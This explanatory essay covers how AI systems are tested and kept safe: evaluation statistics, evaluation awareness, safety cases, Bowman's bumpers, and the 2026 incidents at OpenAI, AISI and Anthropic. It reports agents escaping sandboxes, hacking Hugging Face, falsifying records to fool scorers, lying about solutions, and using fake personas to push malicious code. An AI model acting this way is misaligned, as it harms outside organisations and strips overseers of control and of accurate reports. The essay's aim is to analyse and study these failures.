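Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones for much of 2026. After incidents on 18 May the company took corrective steps, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars that might drive past ramp closures into work sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. The problem then recurred, with eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock,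 and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because it considered them an imminent hazard to public safety. The order became public six days later, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026). Despite that headline, the order covered only California. Waymo itself extended the halt to its other freeway markets, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

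Waymo then filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and then something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the software fix for this on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo still had no fix for that problem at the end of the month, so it kept its cars off freeways. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

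Waymo found it much easier to stop the cars than to repair them. A robotaxi that avoids freeways is still useful, so the company had a safe and tolerable fallback. But the repairs after May failed, and construction zones are not the only example. Federal regulators are investigating whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was in place. Engineers can correct the cases they have seen without correcting the underlying fault, and they find out whether they fixed the fault only when the cars go back on the road.

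Waymo could also have stopped its freeway service at any time that autumn, but it continued through eleven closed-lane incidents until the state made it stop.

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as evidence that safety is good for business. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, then lost its licence and fell behind, and the two writers think the aggressive deployment was the cause. They contrast cars with social media, where researchers still argue about which harms the products caused. When a robotaxi ends up in a construction zone, people can easily blame its maker, which suffers immediately. A chatbot that makes a lonely person slightly more deluded is closer to the social media case.

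### Tablets, aircraft and software

Companies in some industries have to show that a product is safe before they sell it. A drug company must test a new medicine in trials, and an aircraft maker must get its design certified. Most software companies instead release a product, wait for complaints and send out fixes.

Whether trial and error works depends largely on whether a mistake can be repaired afterwards. In the late 1950s a West German company sold the sedative thalidomide, which many women took for morning sickness. Doctors didn't connect it with severe birth defects until 1961, and by then it had harmed more than 10,000 babies. The harm appeared months after the women took the drug and couldn't be undone. An aircraft with a serious fault can't stop in mid-air while engineers work on it. But if a word processor crashes, someone loses an afternoon's work and the maker can send a fix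 overnight.

Industries that demand proof of safety before release still rely on learning afterwards, but they try to expose few people at first. Drug trials are themselves trial and error in steps, usually with a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, and regulators keep watching for side effects after approval. Certification can also fail. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and they grounded the fleet and required design changes only after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

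Many of these industries at first fixed problems only after they occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Companies in American steamboats, meatpacking and early aviation competed for a time by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. The rules tended to come after people had died, an approach that works as long as enough people survive to write them.

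A general-purpose AI model fits neither pattern well. A medicine has a stated use and dose, while the same AI model may write birthday poems for one customer and manage servers for another. Narayanan and Kapoor would regulate the use more than the model, so a hospital using AI to dose patients would have to meet medical standards that would not apply to someone using it to write poems. This seems right for faults that depend on the setting. It does little about a model that might copy itself out of its developer's data centre, because that danger exists before any customer chooses a use. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell thinks companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. If he is even roughly right about the size of the gap, fixing faults after release is a poor approach for the most capable systems.

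### When trial and error is safe

Trial and error is safe when people can see a failure, the damage stays tolerable and reversible, and they can find and repair the fault faster than the damage grows. The cases above and the earlier example of an agent with a company's database meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Case | Can people see the failure? | Does the damage stay limited? | Can they undo it? | Is the repair fast enough? |
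|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Yes, within days, though the first users' ratings hid it | Only partly, with 500 million weekly users | The model, yes; what people did on its advice, no | Yes for most users, after about five days |
| Waymo in closed lanes | Yes, other drivers and police see it happen | Yes, to the people near each car | A wrong turn, yes; a death, no | Stopping is fast, but repairs failed for six months |
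| Thalidomide | Not for several years | No | No | No |
| Agent with a company's database and separate backups | Yes, usually at once | Yes, to that company | Yes, from the backup | Only if the backup already exists |

Meeting one condition can partly make up for failing another. People tolerate a permanent dent in a car because the damage is small. They might tolerate a fast failure if there is little it can damage. Visibility is the hardest condition to do without, since an unseen fault keeps doing damage.

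Whether a response is fast enough depends on how quickly the damage grows. If OpenAI had needed the same five days to deal with a harm that doubled every day, the harm would have been 32 times as large by the end. A harm that doubled every hour would be about 17 million times as large after one day, though more likely it would already have reached everyone it could affect.

These conditions depend on how people set a system up as well as on the system itself. A developer can create them by releasing to a thousand users before a million, or by keeping old versions ready to restore. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) recommends working to make trial and error possible, arguing that long chains of reasoning go wrong without experiments to correct them. But most of that work has to happen before deployment, as with the database backups.

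### Bumpers

In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), the alignment researcher Sam Bowman proposes a way to create these conditions for early AGI, by which he means systems at about the level of a human expert. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. He doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular attempt will work. So developers should expect some attempts to fail and put their effort into catching the failures:

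1. They start with a model that has learned from large amounts of text.
2. They fine-tune it, which means training it further, to be a helpful, harmless and honest agent.
3. At several points they audit it with many methods at once. Some methods look for signs of bad intentions inside the model, and others try to provoke bad behaviour.
4. If they find a warning sign, they quickly look for its likely cause, such as a badly designed reward or a batch of poorly labelled data.
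5. They rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change what seems to have caused the problem and train again.
6. They repeat this until the model appears to be well aligned. If it keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks intractable.
7. They begin to release the model inside and outside the company and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends them back to step 4.

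Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and found that the model was gaming its coding tasks to get rewards without doing the work properly. Anthropic then changed the training, which partly fixed the problem.

The plan rests on Bowman's belief that some known technique would expose a dangerously misaligned early AGI before it caused irreparable harm. He also thinks that existing training methods can align such a system, at least under ideal conditions, though any given attempt may fail. If both beliefs are right, the loop should produce a model that is very likely aligned after fairly few rounds. He is not certain of this, and he accepts that the approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments that a system is safe, which a full safety case would require.

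No single bumper would be good enough, but Bowman thinks half a dozen might be if they are largely independent. If each caught 70% of misaligned models and they failed independently, about one such model in 1,400 would get past all six. But if a model can tell when it is being tested, several bumpers may fail together. To look for shared weaknesses, Bowman wants researchers who know every bumper to build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it through. If it gets through, the bumpers need work. Catching it would be only indirect evidence of safety, because models can be misaligned in so many other ways.

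Repeating the loop can also make passing the tests weaker evidence of alignment. Each round discards models that the tests catch, so after many rounds the remaining model may be one whose misalignment they can't detect. Suppose the tests pass every aligned model and one misaligned model in a hundred. If half of all training runs produce an aligned model, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only one run in a hundred produces an aligned model, that chance is about 50%. A developer doesn't know which case applies, but a long run of failures suggests the second, so it should trust a pass on the fortieth attempt much less than a pass on the second. Bowman thinks that a developer with excellent and varied bumpers might repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening them much, but that with only two or three bumpers, even a handful of rounds could lead to failure.

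Bowman admits other limits. Warning signs may be ambiguous, because there is no sharp line between a mistake and a deliberate pattern of bad behaviour. Each rewind might throw away an expensive training run, which a company will find harder to accept if a competitor is about to launch. The method also weakens as systems become much better than people at reasoning. They would be harder to align and might find ways past the bumpers that no human tester would think of. He hopes that by then trustworthy early AGI will be doing much of the safety research.

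### Problems nobody sees

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against relying on trial and error. If it can deal with alignment, he argues, humanity probably survives anyway, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the situations where it can't. Trial and error could fail because of a sudden jump in AI ability or a deceptive AI, but he thinks it can also fail in simpler ways.

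One way trial and error can fail is that training hides a problem instead of fixing it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard. They soon stop the program from reporting errors, and it fails silently. He thinks training AI on human approval works the same way. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to sit in front of a ball so that a human judge would think it was holding the ball. The GPT-4o update was a mild version of this, since OpenAI had added users' approval to the reward and early users approved of the update.

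Problems can also go unnoticed because nobody thinks to ask the right question. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory test would not have revealed what it did to people's brains. That would have taken a large-scale test lasting decades, and the public's use of leaded petrol more or less became that test. Although the harm built up slowly, people took even longer to find and fix it.

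An AI adviser might not help someone who can't judge its advice. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching an enemy mix gunpowder. One AI tells him the powder will explode, and another tells him the mixing is a ritual that lets the enemy see from afar. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and it would be risky to find out by mixing some himself.

A commenter objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as something that either works or fails. The commenter argued that training on human approval fixes some problems and hides others, and that more research might shift it toward fixing them. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the visible problems without help from alignment researchers, and that the cases in between are rare. This is a strong argument about where researchers should spend their time. It gives much less support to his further claim that relying on trial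 and error will fail for AGI "with probability close to 1", because his examples show how trial and error can fail without establishing how often it does.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that people never have to supervise something much smarter than themselves. They only need agents that reliably follow instructions on, say, research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. They would ask those agents to build a system they can trust with 24-month tasks, and that system would build the next, so each generation would only have to align a successor slightly more capable than itself.

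The weaker agents would need some way to check the stronger one. Many of them could work together to grade a single successor. Or they could ask it hard forecasting questions about past events whose outcomes they know and it doesn't.

Readers of the essay replied that it assumes a trustworthy first generation, which is most of what needs proving. They also doubted that anyone could check alignment research in this way. Forecasts can be checked against past events, but there is no similar test for whether a change to an AI has made it more obedient or better at avoiding supervision. An AI could win over its evaluators with arguments that only look sound, just as the robot hand only appeared to grasp the ball. The essay allows that early agents may scheme against their developers by default, and claims only that nobody has good reason to be sure they will. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*,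 a later response to Wentworth, explores whether careful steps could lead from a mostly correctable AI to a fully correctable one, but calls trying to build a correctable superintelligence reckless and likely to fail.

A lot depends on whether errors shrink or grow from one generation to the next. If each handover has a 99% chance of preserving what people wanted, and nothing repairs a lapse, the chance of preserving it through 50 handovers is about 60%. The hope in the essay is that each generation will instead follow instructions more reliably than the last. Researchers could test this on a small scale by having one model train a slightly stronger one to follow a rule that people can check, repeating the process several times without stepping in, and counting how often each generation breaks the rule.

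People would also need time to look at the results. The essay suggests running 10,000 copies of trusted AI researchers at ten times human speed, so that they do more work in months than the whole field has done so far. At that pace, several generations of AI could pass before anyone had properly examined the first. To keep learning from mistakes, people would have to check each generation before moving on to the next.

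## What can tests before release show?

A developer can test an AI model for faults before releasing it. In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers give the model tasks and record what it does. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or train it further.

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) assessed how much AI research the model could do. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR also had ten working days to use the model, with its reasoning visible, and gave it a few tasks, such as doing open-ended research and writing it up. Most of the evidence therefore came from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

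### Ability and inclination

Evaluations can measure a model's capability, meaning what it is able to do, and its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. For example, a capability test could show whether an agent can find an administrator's password in a company's files, and a propensity test could show whether it tends to use the password without permission to make its task easier.

Success in a capability test is good evidence, because a model that breaks into a well-defended test server has shown that it can. Failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

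The tasks can also be too easy. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of what it knew about earlier models. Scores can also be misleadingly high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted its answers.

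Evaluators may learn more from better access to a company's internal information than from harder tasks. In November, METR published findings on Mythos 5.2 based on using the model and on some information from Anthropic, but it referred readers to a newer assessment for which it had seen much more of the company's internal information.

Propensity tests have a similar asymmetry. Testers who see an agent misuse the password once know that it sometimes does so, but if they never see it happen, they have to decide how many clean runs would be enough evidence that it won't.

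### What ten thousand clean runs prove

Suppose a model has passed every one of *n* test runs. Its true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how high it could plausibly be:

1. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
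3. Take the natural logarithm of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

After *n* test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"), because testers would probably have seen a failure if the rate were any higher.

A model that completes ten thousand test runs without failing could still have a failure rate of 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. A model that never fails would produce the same record, so testers cannot tell from these runs which kind they have. To show with the same confidence that the model would fail no more than once a day, they would need three billion clean runs.

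A 10,000-run test of the agent discussed earlier would show no failures 99% of the time, even though the agent wipes one database per million tasks, or ten a day at full scale.

Even these bounds are usually too optimistic, because test runs are seldom independent. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 400 test cases, with 20 scenarios in 20 versions each that differ only in surface details. If a model passed all 400, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.75%. But if the model always treats the versions of a scenario alike, the testers have only 20 independent results, and the upper bound is about 14%.

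The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Testers can only include situations they have thought of, and a user who wants a model to misbehave will keep trying until something works. Testers can partly fix this by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the new model write another. That works for chatbots, but an agent's work also involves live servers and bank accounts, which testers must imitate or connect to. Connecting to them can do harm during the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs of a British cybersecurity test of Mythos 5.

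Finally, testers have to recognise a failure when it happens. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, tests that tempt models to cheat. The model hardly ever seemed to cheat, and the few cases that the automatic graders flagged looked like grading errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had lied about its solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. A tester who trusted the model's account would have recorded those runs as free of cheating.

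### When a model recognises a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A language model might similarly change its behavior if it recognizes that it is being tested, even if nobody programmed it to. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it can distort results in either direction. The model might behave better than it would in real use because it is being watched, or worse because a simulation has no real consequences.

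*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each one, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess an AI. They then calculated how often a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

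These figures measure what models can do when asked directly, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. The bound holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The real-use transcripts came from public sources, so they may not reflect how any one company's customers use its models. Style also affected the results, as models from every family judged transcripts written by Claude more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini.

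Anthropic has tried to measure a model's awareness of being tested without asking the model. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

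cheema complains that the card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That is a serious omission. If Mythos 5.2 merely became more careful about wording, the audit is still useful. If it refrained from something it would have done to a real customer, the audit is misleading about exactly the behaviour it was meant to find.

One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice put Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could easily cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the model cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

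Other research points the other way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. In tests by Huang and colleagues, models scored an average of 0.71 for awareness of their situation, but only 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotaging controls. Most of these models seem to notice far more about their situation than they exploit, though one exception could matter a great deal.

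Researchers can also suppress the internal signals that a model uses to represent being tested, then see whether it behaves worse. When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions, with limited effects otherwise, according to passages quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic noted that the model may spot misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, in which case the suppression would weaken a defence that also works in real use. The limited effects elsewhere are somewhat reassuring, but the method mostly reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and had less effect on its unspoken awareness, so the model may still have known it was being tested.

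Evaluation awareness can stop testers from reaching any conclusion. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests of one Claude model in 2026. But the model so often said it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Apollo was probably right not to draw a conclusion, since publishing the good results would have given people more confidence than the results justified.

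### From test scores to a safety case

A developer needs an argument to get from a test score to a decision about releasing a model. A safety case is one such argument, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they decommission the system.

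A safety case for the database agent might claim that no customer will permanently lose its data. Even if the agent has passed 10,000 tests, it could still wipe a database once in about 3,300 tasks, so a company giving it 100 tasks a day could lose its database roughly once a month. The test score alone is not enough, but the developer could add that the agent has no access to the backups, with evidence from hostile testers who tried to get it to reach them. The developer could also use drills to show that staff can restore a database within an hour. Together these make a decent argument, and critics can see which part to attack. The argument would no longer hold if a customer connected the agent to a power grid.

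Some safety cases rest on the claim that a model is unable to do serious harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists a UK AI Security Institute template for these "inability arguments". They are attractive because they don't depend on the model's intentions, but they require an upper limit on what the model can do, and METR could not find one for Mythos 5 with its test tasks.

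Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what developers argue when they can no longer rely on a model's inability to cause harm. One of the eight main claims in its case about misalignment is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. Tests of behaviour are only part of the support for this claim. Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment.

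But the supports are less independent than they look. A good record with earlier models is weak evidence if Anthropic's methods would have missed the same fault in those models. The report admits that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. It also relies on judgements such as "somewhat unlikely", which nobody can calculate from test results.

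A safety case is most useful if its author says beforehand what result would defeat it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that in Anthropic's biological weapons tests, no expert team using Mythos 5.2 produced a plan that graders rated above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agrees that the model did not cross the company's higher risk threshold, but asks what score would have. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Naming a score beforehand wouldn't remove that doubt, but it would make a bad result harder to explain away.

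### Predicting loss of control

Nobody can safely let a model escape human control to find out whether it would, so in a November 2026 study Huang and colleagues tried to predict the danger from simpler behaviour. They assume that losing control of a model requires three things at once: a misaligned motive, such as self-preservation; the ability to do harm, such as by hacking; and the ability to evade monitoring, such as by deceiving people. They divided these into 13 aspects, measured them with 29 sets of tests and multiplied the three resulting scores.

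Because the score is motive times ability times evasion, a low value for any one of them lowers the whole score. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for ability and 0.4 for evasion would score about 0.1. If training halved its misaligned motives, the score would halve too. The 13 models in the study scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

The researchers then tested the models in the 20 simulated scenarios. In one, an agent on a shared server needed more memory than was available, and Gemini 3 Pro shut down other programs to get it. A run counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful goal and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, did not catch it.

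The scores predicted the failures fairly well. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was only 0.57 when each model was compared in each scenario separately, so the score is better at identifying risky models than at showing where a particular model will fail. The sample is also small. Even if the 13 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the main correlation would run from about 0.54 to 0.95, and the uncertainty is probably greater because five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

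The scenarios also supplied much of the motive. The instructions for the server scenario described shutting down competitors as a normal part of competing for resources. In another scenario, the instructions told an agent analysing malware to save the dangerous code in a hidden folder before deleting the sample. A model that obeys is dangerous in the hands of a bad customer, but its obedience is not evidence that it would come up with such a plan itself. Some correlation was also to be expected, because each scenario combined three of the aspects that the score measures.

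The study shows that simple tests can predict the results of more elaborate tests. It cannot show how often control would fail in real use, because nobody has a set of real losses of control to compare with the scores. It also cannot show what score would be dangerous. A model that behaved well until misbehaving had a real chance of success could do well in both the simple tests and the simulations.

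The score helps developers choose what to fix. For Qwen3.5-27B, training against only its worst motives cut the average failure rate from 32% to 25%. Training against all five motives did no better and reduced the model's general ability more. When the researchers also told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect, the rate fell to 22%. A developer could do all this before release, but a model that still fails in more than a fifth of such cases is not well controlled.

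### Which failures testing can foresee

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*). It also finds that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). The gap is much wider for some failures than for others.

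| Failure | What a test would need | Can developers foresee it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent often deletes files when an instruction is unclear | A few hundred ordinary tasks | Yes |
| A model can break into a well-defended server | A realistic server, good tools and a model that tries | Yes, if it succeeds; a failed attempt proves less |
| An agent wipes one database per million tasks | About three million clean, varied runs to rule it out | Rarely, though they can foresee the damage and keep backups |
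| A fault appears only after days of work, or among thousands of copies | Tests that last as long or use as many copies | Sometimes, at considerable cost |
| A chatbot slowly makes some users more dependent on it | Many people and several months | Mostly not before release |
| A model misbehaves only when it is sure that it is not in a test | Tests that it cannot recognise, or reliable evidence from inside the model | Not from its behaviour in tests it recognises |

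Developers should therefore treat good and bad results differently. A serious failure in a realistic test is a strong reason not to release a model, even if it happens only once. A clean record justifies limited use. If a model passes *n* representative tests without a failure, then by the rule of three it could plausibly fail up to about three times in the next *n* uses and 30 times in the next 10*n*. A developer that expands use tenfold at a time, and only after a clean record at the previous level, could keep the plausible number of failures at each step to about 30.

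Unlike thirty unwanted purchases, thirty regional blackouts would be intolerable. If a single failure could be irreversible, the developer can't rely on counting test runs without failures and needs some other reason to believe that the system can't cause one, such as a physical switch that the system can't operate.

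## What did the 2026 testing incidents show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI had not released and did not intend to release carried out most of the break-in. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in their own tests had also acted against real people or organisations. Researchers who study loss of control usually have to simulate it, as Huang and colleagues did, but in these incidents the agents reached real computers, and staff had to notice and respond.

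### Ten weeks at OpenAI

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous requests, because it wanted to know what the models could do without them.

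The trouble had started two months earlier, in ordinary training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared internal system, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and wrote their own, and soon they had an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time, according to a technical report OpenAI released in August. But in early July the leaders in charge of security incidents still did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

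On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a message board, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. They may have discounted the alert about hacking because it came from a hacking test.

Late on 4 July the agents overloaded the shared system and it stopped working. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the system offline, closed the gaps it had found and rebuilt it. The rebuild incidentally wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents found another way to leave messages and another way to reach the internet.

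Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, running their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloading four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its data, not yet knowing that its own agents were the intruders.

On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. Agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters that day. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and told the public the next day. By 23 July, its staff had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, but they later found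 another version, which they shut down on 29 July.

### More than a thousand agents

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never used the main board. Some of those that found it refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the others' conduct "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

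The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it legitimately. Some experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents obtained their answers, so the attack did not raise their scores.

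Impossible tasks seem to have triggered much of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Training had also sometimes taught the agents that cheating would be rewarded. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found the hidden original, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI found that agents probed off-limits parts of their environment more and more often over one training run.

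The outside investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read. They relied heavily on AI agents to read them, including one that had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said they did not believe that agent had deceived them but could not confirm this, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The investigators looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, so the public's knowledge of the warnings in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

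### The British tests and Anthropic's

AISI was testing whether seven models could break into simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent posed as several invented people online to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

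The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the ten runs were not ten independent failures.

Anthropic searched its earlier test runs for such cases only after OpenAI's announcement. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, at three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, and at first they mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

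The three models behaved differently as they saw more evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing booby-trapped software would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The software ran on 15 outside computers. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real. That is encouraging, but it was a single run, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from the comparison.

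Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 10,000 runs would miss this kind of failure about two-thirds of the time. It would miss it more often if failures cluster, as four of these six did.

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agents came to be online | They got past their isolation | AISI allowed it on purpose | A misconfiguration that nobody had noticed |
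| How the tester found out | A general security alert | A general security alert | A search of old records |
| How long that took | About eight days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in | Up to three days, then about an hour to contain it | About three months for the earliest case |
| Known damage | Servers, credentials and private code at Hugging Face compromised; limited misuse of other services | Limited effects, with no known harm | Systems entered at three organisations, and several hundred rows of one company's data exposed |

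### How much the test conditions explain

All three testers had deliberately reduced the safeguards, because filters that block a model's attempts would keep testers from learning what it can do. OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym tests with the tools and instructions its models have in ChatGPT. Under those conditions, the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. These incidents therefore don't show how often a customer's agent would do the same.

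Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. A Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's own analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

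Mitchell's description fits Anthropic's tests fairly well, and Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The description fits OpenAI's and AISI's tests less well. OpenAI had asked its agents to attack the software in the exercise, but some of them reasoned that Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway. AISI's agents sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that AI companies have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to prevent such behaviour and still can't.

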